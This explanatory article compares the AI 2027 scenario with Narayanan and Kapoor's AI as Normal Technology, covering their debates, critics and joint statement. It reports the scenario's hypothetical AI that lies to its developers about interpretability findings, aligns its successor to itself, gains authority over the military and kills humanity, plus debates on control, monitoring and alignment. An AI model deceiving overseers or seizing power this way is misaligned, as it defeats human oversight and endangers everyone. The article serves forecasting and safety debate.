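# "Two Paths for A.I.": AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology as Rival Visions

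## The essay and the two documents it compared, spring 2025

"Two Paths for A.I.", an essay by the journalist Joshua Rothman published in *The New Yorker* on 27 May 2025, compares two documents with opposing views of where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading. In AI 2027, a scenario released on 3 April, AI systems take over AI research, advance far beyond human ability within about a year, and end up deciding what happens to humanity. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute paper dated 15 April, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, with people in control throughout. This description of the essay is second-hand and covers only the comparison, not Rothman's reasoning about it.

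Rothman had described two similar scenarios to the host David Remnick earlier that year, while discussing a previous essay on the radio in WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*. In one, AI learns to improve itself and arrives within a year or two, and the public has little chance to intervene. In the other, it "just takes a while", which gives the public time to agree on limits, such as a law against computers that pose as adults to prey on children.

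### AI 2027

The scenario has five authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit in Berkeley. Eli Lifland is a top-ranked competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen had worked in AI safety research and policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing his degrees at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material in a livelier style, but he disclaims credit for the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

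Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) report that they wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the period after it, and so on to an ending, before scrapping the draft and starting again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-played simulations of a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. Separate research supplements cover topics including timelines, computing power, security and the goals that AI systems might acquire. The team calls forecasting of this kind impossible and compares it to predicting the course of a third world war, but argues that concrete predictions let others judge years later who was right. In an earlier scenario, from August 2021, Kokotajlo correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, but by the team's own account he also got many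 things wrong.

When AI 2027 came out, 2027 was the authors' modal, or single most likely, year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of cognitive work. The median, the year by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, is later than the mode when there is a long tail of slower possibilities. The authors' medians were somewhat later than 2027, and they added a note saying so in November 2025. Showing that AGI won't arrive in 2027 would therefore refute less of their forecast than the title suggests.

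AI 2027 begins in mid-2025, when companies are selling AI agents as personal assistants. The agents bungle many tasks, although those that write code sometimes save a programmer days of work. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is building the world's largest data centers and is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. It decides to focus on AI that is good at AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that coding suits this plan because a computer can check much of the work automatically, which provides plenty of training feedback. By early 2026, OpenBrain's model Agent-1 has sped up algorithmic progress, or improvement in the methods for building AI, by 50%. Agent-1 still can't replace a researcher, and AI 2027 compares it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management.

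Recursive self-improvement follows. AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. AI 2027 tracks this loop with the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster the company makes algorithmic progress than it would without AI help. The multipliers in the table come from AI 2027, and division gives the last column.

| Stage | Multiplier | Time to make one ordinary year of progress |
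|---|---|---|
| Agent-1, early 2026 | 1.5 | 8 months |
| Superhuman Coder | 4 | 3 months |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | 25 | about 2 weeks |
| Superhuman Remote Worker | 100 | under 4 days |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | 250 | about a day and a half |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | about 4½ hours |

In the scenario, a Superhuman AI Researcher can do the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which retells the scenario in an appendix, places the superhuman coder in March 2027. By summer OpenBrain is running hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. Forecasters call such a rapid rise an intelligence explosion. The rest of the plot depends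 on it, because with a multiplier stuck at 1.5, OpenBrain would have only a good product and a modest lead.

Competition with China leaves no time for caution. In mid-2026 China holds about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its leading company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind. The Chinese government pools the country's AI research and starts a giant data center beside a nuclear power plant. That does not close the gap, so in early 2027 Chinese agents steal the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of OpenBrain's best model, whose security cannot stop a determined state. The theft shrinks the American lead and draws the US government deeper into the company.

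Meanwhile OpenBrain is increasingly failing at alignment, the effort to get an AI system to act in accordance with human values and intentions. Its staff train each model to follow a written specification, but they cannot look inside the model to check whether it has adopted the rules or only learned to pass the tests. Earlier models sometimes lie. A later one develops long-term goals, plots against its makers and begins aligning its successor to itself. Researchers then catch it lying about the results of interpretability research, the study of a model's inner workings, possibly because that research would have exposed it. The news leaks, and OpenBrain and senior defense officials must choose between continuing with the model and returning to a weaker one. The evidence against the model is only suggestive, and a rival is a few months behind.

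AI 2027 has two endings. In the "race" ending, which was written first, OpenBrain presses on, and the government deploys its AI throughout the military and the policy staff. The AI cites the contest with China whenever it wants a wider role. It directs a rapid build-up of robots, and once there are enough of them it kills all humans with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the United States merges its leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers. They change to a design whose written reasoning people can monitor, and they build a superintelligence that follows orders from a small committee of company leaders and officials. Humanity's future then depends on how the committee uses its power, and its members happen to use it mostly well. AI 2027 includes this second ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, and it states that neither ending is a recommendation.

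### AI as Normal Technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, so the word doesn't mean minor. They use it to contrast their view with the tendency, in both hopeful and fearful forecasts, to treat AI as something like a separate species. The phrase "normal technology" is meant as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe present AI as a tool, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and argue that people can and should stay in control of it, which they think requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. A reader can accept one of these claims and reject another, for example by agreeing that today's systems are tools but doubting that the systems of 2035 will be.

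The prediction depends on separating stages that public discussion tends to conflate. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products and applications. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the product's spread into everyday use across an economy, as organizations restructure around it. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors review scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion comes when large numbers of law firms start using the tool.

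*AI as Normal Technology* argues that each stage has its own speed limit, and that a better model removes none of the later ones. In a later recap, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the authors say that companies still have to build products, change how their staff work and satisfy regulators. They treat highly consequential tasks separately, because a hospital or a court cannot adopt a tool as casually as a student can. Their favored precedent is the electrification of factories. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, describe how owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little until they had redesigned the building and the work around the new power source. The paper therefore estimates that transformative economic effects will take decades.

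That history is good evidence about diffusion but bears less directly on invention, where the two documents disagree. Steve Newman, in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, observes that superintelligence in AI 2027 emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory, while for Narayanan and Kapoor progress comes from repeated exchange between research and real-world use. Slow adoption holds back capability too if AI methods can improve only through customers, accidents and years of practical experience, but it affects only the outside world if a laboratory can get most of what it needs from its own computers. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 team later identified this question as its main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor.

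Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments would matter even if AI capabilities advanced rapidly. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" because the usual account conflates intelligence, the capacity to solve problems, with power, the ability to change the world. Power depends on tools, money, permissions and the cooperation of others, so a brilliant system that can only send recommendations to a clerk has little of it. The limits on AI's power therefore lie largely outside the system, a point they develop in their September 2025 restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. People can monitor and audit an AI system, restrict what it can access and build in a way to stop it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect such control to make up a growing share of human jobs. Their argument depends on organizations keeping these limits even when they would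 benefit from removing them. Such incentives defeat the limits in AI 2027, where officials give the AI authority because it performs well and China is close behind.

"AI as Normal Technology" bases its policy advice on the same view of AI. It covers accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, and mainly recommends reducing uncertainty about AI and building resilience, a society's capacity to absorb and recover from harms it did not foresee. Against misuse, this means many defenses spread across many institutions. The paper opposes nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands, and argues that this approach is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. It also warns that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be normal, since the likely problems would then be familiar ones such as inequality.

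The two documents are different kinds of forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome, attach no probabilities, and say that they are stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition. They don't try to predict what comes after the world of advanced AI they describe, arguing that nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have predicted computers. Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose one path, set it in the year they considered most likely, and filled it with figures. This difference in genre explains some of the gap between a story about 2027 and an essay about decades.

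### One drug in two accounts

A hypothetical new medicine shows where each side expects delay. Suppose an AI system designs a molecule that should stop a particular cancer.

On the normal technology thesis, most of the wait for a new drug comes after a candidate has been found. Mahajan, who works for a startup that applies AI to cancer therapies, writes in *AI After Drug Development* that finding candidates is not the bottleneck. ProMarket puts the cost of bringing one drug to market at roughly $2.6 billion, most of it spent on clinical trials and the failures within them, and reports that AI has so far made almost no difference there. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that trials would not become a formality even if AI produced drugs that were nearly certain to work, because trials also generate the biological data that researchers use to learn about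 the disease and the compound. After the trials, regulators still have to approve the drug, insurers have to cover it and doctors have to change their habits to prescribe it.

In AI 2027, the delay comes earlier, in AI research itself. Through 2026 and most of 2027, OpenBrain's best systems work on AI, which requires computers but no patients. The research has to wait for training runs and experiments, but the waits shrink as the multiplier rises. The cancer drug comes later, from a system well beyond any human scientist, in a country whose government wants that system deployed quickly. The scenario also avoids red tape through special economic zones where AI-run industry escapes the ordinary delays, as the Substack writer dkalish points out in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*. A tumor would still take months to respond to treatment, but the struggle over who controls superintelligence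 would be over by then.

So a ten-year wait for the drug would fit the normal technology thesis but would not, on its own, count against the central claim of AI 2027. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes takeoff, how quickly capabilities improve, from diffusion, how quickly those capabilities transform the economy. A fast takeoff can go with slow diffusion, a combination some people find especially worrying because outsiders would see little of what was happening inside the laboratories.

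### The earlier meetings

The contrast is older than Rothman's essay. On 6 May 2025, three weeks before the essay appeared, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation staged a debate between the two visions, which dkalish summarized. In November 2024, before either document was published, the science magazine Undark brought Kokotajlo and Narayanan together on a podcast, *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?*

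Kokotajlo summarized the plot of AI 2027. Within a few years, AI would do the work of a research engineer. It would lack "research taste", the judgment to pick experiments worth running, until companies trained that too. AI research would then go at least ten times faster, and superintelligence would follow, probably less than a year after the research-engineer milestone. He gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, so his median at the time was also 2027, and said he would be wrong if none of this had happened by 2030. He put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 20%, and of some sort of catastrophe at about 70%.

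Narayanan saw a nontrivial chance that AI would automate AI research within five or ten years, and called such research one of the most automatable things there is. He doubted that AI would go on to acquire the skills of thousands of other professions, where he expected social factors to become "intrinsic barriers to further technical development". He also distrusted the appearance of acceleration, describing AI progress as a series of S-shaped curves, each of which feels exponential until it flattens and the field needs a new idea. Kokotajlo answered that automated researchers would supply the new ideas, including systems that learn on the job as fast as people do. Narayanan thought this was possible but unlikely. He put the chance of AGI by 2029 or 2030 at no more than 1%, and found one in a million more believable than 50%.

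Part of that gap may come from the definition of AGI. Both men used the term to mean AI that can do every economically valuable task, including law, medicine and therapy as well as programming. Someone who expects AI research to be automated early and the professions later will give AGI a very low probability, even if they accept that the loop at the center of Kokotajlo's story could start.

Narayanan and Kokotajlo were closer on safety than one would expect from their numbers. Narayanan said that a society relying on alignment for its safety has "already lost", and that external constraints should keep AI systems from ever reaching the kind of autonomy that superintelligence implies. Kokotajlo liked the idea and wondered aloud whether two years at OpenAI had lowered his standards. He wanted laws requiring companies to tell the public and the government how advanced their systems were, so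 that people would have time to react before AGI arrived. Narayanan also strongly supported such laws, because they would help against the more ordinary dangers that concerned him.

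## How the contrast was received, June to September 2025

In August 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein presented AI 2027 and the normal technology thesis as "two different visions" of the coming years. His column, which also ran in the Oman Observer as *How GPT-5 surprised me* (2025), endorsed neither. Klein thought AI 2027 depended largely on the assumption that AI would become good at automating AI research in early 2026, and he doubted that a superintelligence could take power without making obvious mistakes. But he was shocked by how far AI had already spread without official approval. Lawyers, for instance, more often reported using it on their own than through tools their firms had adopted.

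Steve Newman covered the two documents in consecutive posts for Second Thoughts and reduced the normal technology thesis to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that no fast path leads to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is to keep people in charge of AI even when it becomes tempting to let it run alone. More capable AI would strengthen that temptation, so the choice partly depends on the prediction. Newman concluded that readers of either document should watch how fast capabilities improve.

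There is little sign that Rothman's essay spread the pairing. Newman's comparison and Klein's syndicated column don't mention it, and the Americans for Responsible Innovation debate came before it. Narayanan and Kapoor do list the essay with other press coverage at the end of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, alongside three *New York Times* opinion pieces and an *Economist* article. The timing of *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* probably did more to spread the pairing. They came out within two weeks of each other. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose publication date depended on a Knight Institute symposium, say this was pure coincidence.

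The AI 2027 team answered Narayanan and Kapoor that summer in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Circumstances, the team writes, had cast the two groups as foils, one side known for saying that AI will be fast and the other for saying that it will be slow. They call this a simplification, but a fairly accurate one. They then dispute six theses that they find in the paper:

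1. Advanced AI will be slow to diffuse.
2. Strict "speed limits" hold back AI progress.
3. Superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible.
4. Control is enough to keep AI safe, even without alignment.
5. Policymakers can give low priority to a category of "speculative" risks.
6. Nobody needs to prepare for risks that are not yet immediate.

### How fast AI spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their case for slow diffusion on decisions in which mistakes hurt people. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical models, and none used the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Narayanan and Kapoor see safety as a major reason, because it is harder to foresee how a complex model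 will fail. Their example is a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

"AI as Normal Technology" also questions how quickly AI is spreading in less dangerous settings. A survey found that 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, two years after the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years. But most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and a computer cost far more than a chatbot account.

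The AI Futures Project team replies that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious adopters, while the boldest ones set the pace of adoption. To adopt a sepsis predictor, a hospital had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the software to its records and train its staff, whereas a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask what is missing. The team cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also points to xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in July 2025. The company briefly took Grok down, and after it returned, millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

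In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor respond by distinguishing deployment from diffusion. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that does not show how many use it, for how long or for what. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. The American Medical Association did find that most doctors used AI, but its count included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider even that use sensible, since an unreliable system can still help catch errors.

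Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI adoption feels faster than earlier waves, and they no longer attribute this mainly to bias. People who went online in the 1990s had years to get used to the idea while prices fell and websites multiplied. A new AI feature reaches everyone at once, so people must keep deciding whether to use it, even if they usually decide against it.

The surveys of doctors measured different things, so the low figure does not refute the high one. The choice of which adopters to count matters more. An economist estimating productivity needs to know how many working hours involve AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor's numbers are more relevant for that purpose. AI 2027, however, mainly requires rapid adoption by the AI companies, the government and the military. The companies face little regulation and already use their own models. In a survey the AI Futures Project team cites,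 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI developers, a step the scenario had placed in late 2026. Evidence from hospitals and courts is a poor guide to adoption in any of these groups. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics, so they do not address the setting in which AI 2027 expects rivalry to overcome caution.

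The reply also has a weakness. In a footnote, the team mentions a study in which AI made programmers less productive, and jokes that a tool that helped would spread even faster. But the study also implies that people can adopt a tool quickly and gain nothing from it, which is a good reason to distrust user counts.

### Whether experience sets a speed limit

The dispute over speed limits centers on a comparison between chess and driving. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets a car drive in more realistic conditions and the data from those drives improves the software, but the process has taken more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to safety, since a developer cannot put a thousand times as many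 cars on the road after each improvement. They expect the same limit wherever AI must learn from the world rather than from existing text or a simulation. To discover new medicines or better economic policies, AI would probably need experiments on people and organizations, which societies won't let anyone scale up rapidly.

The AI Futures Project team points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. The team argues that self-driving cars took decades because of poor data efficiency, meaning that the systems learned too little from a given amount of experience. If AI became at least as data-efficient as a person, development would take less time. The team sees no reason to assume that it can't, and treats data efficiency as something that improves with computing power and better algorithms. They apply the same argument to social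 knowledge, since ChatGPT already has hundreds of millions of conversations a day and a sufficiently efficient learner might learn a great deal from them without running any experiments.

A reader who had taught adults to ride motorcycles objected in the comments that teenagers may not be learning from scratch. Riders turn a corner by first steering slightly the wrong way, yet beginners do this without instruction and often don't believe it when told. Perhaps evolution had already supplied most of the skill, and the lessons only teach people to apply it to a new machine. If so, the teenager's twenty hours are weaker evidence of how little experience an AI would need.

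A car that learned to drive as fast as a teenager would need fewer miles of training, but its maker would still need many miles to show that it rarely kills anyone, because fatal crashes are rare. Much of the delay in transport, as in medicine, comes from proving to other people that a product works safely, and faster learning does not remove that delay. An AI laboratory does not have to convince a regulator before it starts its next experiment, so the driving example is weakest as a guide to AI research, the stage on which AI 2027 depends.

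Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that ideas in AI research are turning over as fast as the number of papers is growing, which doubles in under two years. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and transformers have now dominated the field for most of a decade. A study of more than a billion citations across 241 subjects found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect automation to take over AI research gradually, without a single moment at which recursive self-improvement begins.

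The AI 2027 team accepts that progress will be gradual, in that their own model has no sudden jumps. But its curves become very steep, and they compare it to the face of Mount Everest. They agree that conformity could slow AI research, but think the field is moving fast, judging by measures of algorithmic progress. They were surprised that "AI as Normal Technology" treats recursive self-improvement as a side issue, since they regard it as the main disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in the guide that they gave it little space because a system cannot remove external bottlenecks by improving its own design. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. It therefore matters to the dispute, even if they don't consider it the main disagreement.

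### The other four theses

The AI Futures Project team defends the idea of superintelligence with a joke from a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues. *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* jokingly used the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Like intelligence, size has no single scale, and a long thin snake might count as bigger or smaller than a person, yet everyone agrees that a jumbo jet is larger. The team thinks "more intelligent" is similarly vague when comparing Mozart with Einstein but clear when comparing Mozart with a tree shrew.

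The two sides disagree more concretely about forecasting and persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that much of the remaining error in forecasting comes from chance. The AI 2027 team replies that there is no reason to put the limit at the present human level, because forecasters have kept improving. Philip Tetlock identified unusually accurate "superforecasters", and the forecasting site Metaculus later found better ways to combine many people's predictions. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that this history supports them. They never meant that biology fixed human ability, and they expect people to improve further by using AI. They doubt that extra computation gives AI a decisive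 advantage over a team of experts with good tools, as it does in chess, so a contest between AI and unaided people would not settle the disagreement.

The argument about control depends on how capable the AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor compare misuse of AI to phishing, which email filters, browser warnings and staff training stop better than any restriction on writing emails. The AI Futures Project team agrees that such defenses work against ordinary criminals, and expects similar controls to gain time while AI is close to human level. But the team thinks a superintelligence would resemble a hostile state. An intelligence service defending itself against a hostile state also has to worry about whether its own staff are loyal, which is why the team considers alignment indispensable.

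The remaining disputes are about uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before later measurements resolved the question. They say nuclear war is different because no measurement will tell us whether it is coming. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, like the asteroid. The AI 2027 team answers that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too, and that in early March 2020 some people saw no need to worry about a pandemic because they thought the case for one depended too much on unproven assumptions. The pandemic comparison is a fair warning against waiting for proof, but it doesn't show how much to spend on any particular danger. The team also had to infer that Narayanan and Kapoor wanted policymakers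 to neglect catastrophic misalignment, since their paper doesn't explicitly recommend doing so.

On distant risks, the team guesses from an analogy in the paper that Narayanan and Kapoor might place the next great transformation 50 to 100 years away. The team argues that even then it would affect people's children, and that some modest preparation would be worthwhile. Both groups favor transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and international cooperation, and the team ends its reply warmly, describing Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents".

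### The September guide

Narayanan and Kapoor returned the compliment but declined to answer point by point, because they felt that the reply mostly failed to address their argument. Their guide of 9 September instead restates their thesis as the causal claim that a long chain of stages, set out in their original paper, lies between an increase in AI capability and its impact on society. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, which gives individuals, firms and governments many points at which to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore worry less about the speed of capability development, which Newman had advised people to watch.

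Narayanan and Kapoor also explain that "normal" does not mean predictable. AI companions and "AI psychosis", one of the harms linked to chatbots that flatter their users, surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections did not materialize. Nor does "normal" mean that AI progress will stall. Interest in "AI as Normal Technology" surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, and Narayanan and Kapoor told these new sympathizers that they might have misunderstood the paper. Its framework predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so the success or failure of a single model shouldn't change whether people accept it.

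Stated this way, the thesis is very hard to refute. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a very weak claim that many readers find "almost tautological". But the guide also contains strong claims, including that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The causal chain doesn't establish either claim. Nor does gradual change make AI an ordinary technology, because a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones, as oliviahelens later objected in *AI is Not Normal Technology*.

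Many readers looked for a position between the two documents. Narayanan and Kapoor think finding one is harder than it appears, because each document is a coherent worldview with its own account of how technology affects society, and mixing the two risks inconsistency. When the AI 2027 team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much like 2025. When asked about 2035 or 2045, they replied that such scenarios make sense only within the other worldview. They say that if they are wrong, they are probably completely wrong. They also suggest that people who want a moderate view may find that the normal technology thesis already is one.

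Elsewhere in the same guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, and that one can coherently accept the first without the second. This allows a middle position, in which the economy changes over decades but advanced AI is hard to control. They were also already working with the AI 2027 authors on a joint statement of what both groups agreed on.

### Objections to the pairing

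Other critics doubted that either document described what was strange about AI. Ethan Zuckerman, in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), sympathized with the normal technology thesis and supported it with an example from radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic has since adopted more than 250 AI models and employs 55% more radiologists. But Zuckerman objected to the word "normal" because it suggests that people can understand AI as they understand earlier machines. For about a day in May 2025, Grok answered questions on almost any subject with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. When the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asked why, Grok quoted an instruction that its makers had supposedly given it. Either the instruction was real and had effects that its author didn't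 intend, or Grok had invented a plausible explanation. Zuckerman thinks programmers can no longer assume that a computer will do exactly what they tell it and that any errors are their own.

The guide addresses only part of this. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's effects on society are unpredictable, but they attribute this to complex interactions between people and technology, as with cars or social media. Zuckerman, by contrast, was describing a machine whose behavior puzzles its builders. Their original paper does treat such opacity as a reason for caution in hospitals and courts. Despite this opacity, xAI released an untested update two months after the South Africa episode.

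Klein worried about dependence on AI and about how constant access to it would affect children as they grow up. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge such effects and recommend resilience, but they don't try to predict what the effects will be. The computer scientist Ben Recht was blunter, rejecting both "snake oil" and "normal technology" as "ridiculous extremes that are palatable for clicks" in a passage that the political scientist Henry Farrell quotes in *Understanding AI as a social technology*. Both labels are Narayanan and Kapoor's own, the first from their earlier book *AI Snake Oil*, so Recht was not strictly comparing their view with AI 2027. They have a good answer to the charge of extremism, because they expect profound change and their forecasts for jobs are at the more aggressive end of what economists predict. But that answer doesn't address Recht's other charge, that such labels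 ignore how complex and weird computing is.

Farrell objected to the terms of the debate. He thinks it concerns "speed and shoggoths", meaning how soon AI will matter and whether it will turn on its makers. Shoggoths are alien servants who rebel against their masters in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and AI engineers adopted them as an image of language models. Farrell thinks the debate leaves out how AI reorganizes relations among people. He proposes treating AI as a social technology, like a market or a bureaucracy. A market condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into prices, and a bureaucracy sorts people's lives into categories that officials can act on. A language model similarly condenses a vast body of human writing into something people can use, and it may change who knows what and who gets to decide.

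Farrell also explains slow diffusion differently. Narayanan and Kapoor describe bottlenecks that organizations must work through, while Farrell sees political struggles over which changes should happen and who should benefit. He borrows from the statistician Cosma Shalizi the idea that the "Singularity", the moment when technology transforms human life beyond recognition, began with the Industrial Revolution. He had read the September guide and credited Narayanan and Kapoor with accepting that AI will have unexpected social consequences, but found that they had little to say about those consequences beyond resilience. He also writes that his fellow social scientists are nowhere near ready to do the job. Farrell insists that his view is not a compromise between the two documents, though he thinks it is much easier to reach from the normal technology thesis than from AI 2027.

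## What the two groups agreed on in November 2025

The joint statement began at a closed workshop on the automation of AI research that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team attended, as did Sayash Kapoor and the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini. Over two days they looked for predictions about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement of what the two groups had in common, and the others revised it until it represented their views. Asterisk Magazine published the result on 12 November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Narayanan and Kapoor signed for AI as Normal Technology, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen signed for AI 2027.

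*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), CSET's account of the workshop, suggests why the search failed. It reports that participants with strong views fell into two clusters. One expected rapid progress to superintelligence, and the other expected progress to level off while AI still fell short of people in some key areas. Each cluster could explain away evidence that seemed to favor the other. When a model fumbles with a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress see poor software tools that someone will soon fix. When AI takes over more research tasks, the fast-progress group sees acceleration, while the slow-progress group sees the easy tasks running out. Two groups can therefore agree about 2027 because their theories predict the same things until late in AI's development. Such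 agreement is weak evidence that they share an outlook, and few early observations could settle the dispute.

### Five forecasts and six policy positions

Five of the essay's eleven points are forecasts:

1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology.
2. Strong AGI developed and deployed in the near future would not be.
3. AI will probably soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability.
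4. AI may still regularly fail at mundane tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
5. AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet.

The third and fourth points are compatible because a system can do well on average and still, at its worst, do far worse than any person. Both groups thought that by 2027 or 2028 a single system might outscore the best people on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 or Gemini 2.5. Yet none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't book London by accident, while an AI system might get lost on the page, fail to book anything and then lie about it. Narayanan and Kapoor have since co-written a paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately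 from accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). The AI 2027 authors expect such flaws to disappear within ten years, and plausibly within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to last much longer.

The other six points concern policy. Both groups think alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would keep current systems from controlling data centers, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. Both already favored transparency rules and whistleblower protections, and they also want independent auditors to test systems during and after training, and legal protection for outside safety researchers. They want governments to build enough expertise to follow the industry. They also agree that the diffusion of AI through the economy is generally good, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence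 explosion.

Each of the last two points required one side to shift its position somewhat. AI 2027's darker ending depends on a government deploying AI everywhere, but the group behind it accepts that everyday use brings benefits and teaches people about the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor, who had written little about recursive self-improvement, accept that rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic. This narrows the previous summer's dispute about preparing for speculative risks. The point about critical systems is weaker than it sounds because it covers only current AI. In a footnote, the AI 2027 group adds that handing important decisions to AI might eventually make sense, once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or adequately controlled. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep deciding how AI is used.

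### Normal until strong AGI

The essay's claim to common ground rests mostly on its first two forecasts, which depend on how it defines "strong AGI". Kapoor and colleagues use the term for AI that can learn, adapt, act alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can therefore do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Until such AI exists, they expect people whose tasks AI takes over to move to other tasks. They also expect AI research to accelerate, "but not dramatically so", because automating one part of it would leave another part as the bottleneck. Strong AGI would end this pattern because it would also be better than people at moving to the new tasks.

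That makes the second forecast close to true by definition. Anyone can accept that machines able to replace people at everything would transform society, however likely they think such machines are. The first forecast has more content because it commits the AI 2027 authors to a fairly ordinary period beforehand. But they partly retract this in another footnote, saying that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI. They need this qualification because in their scenario, AI that is superhuman only at coding already makes algorithmic progress four times as fast.

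The two groups don't mean quite the same thing by strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as a joint property of a system and its environment, so in their view it could not be completed in a laboratory before release. The agreement therefore mostly shifts the dispute to whether, how and when strong AGI will arrive.

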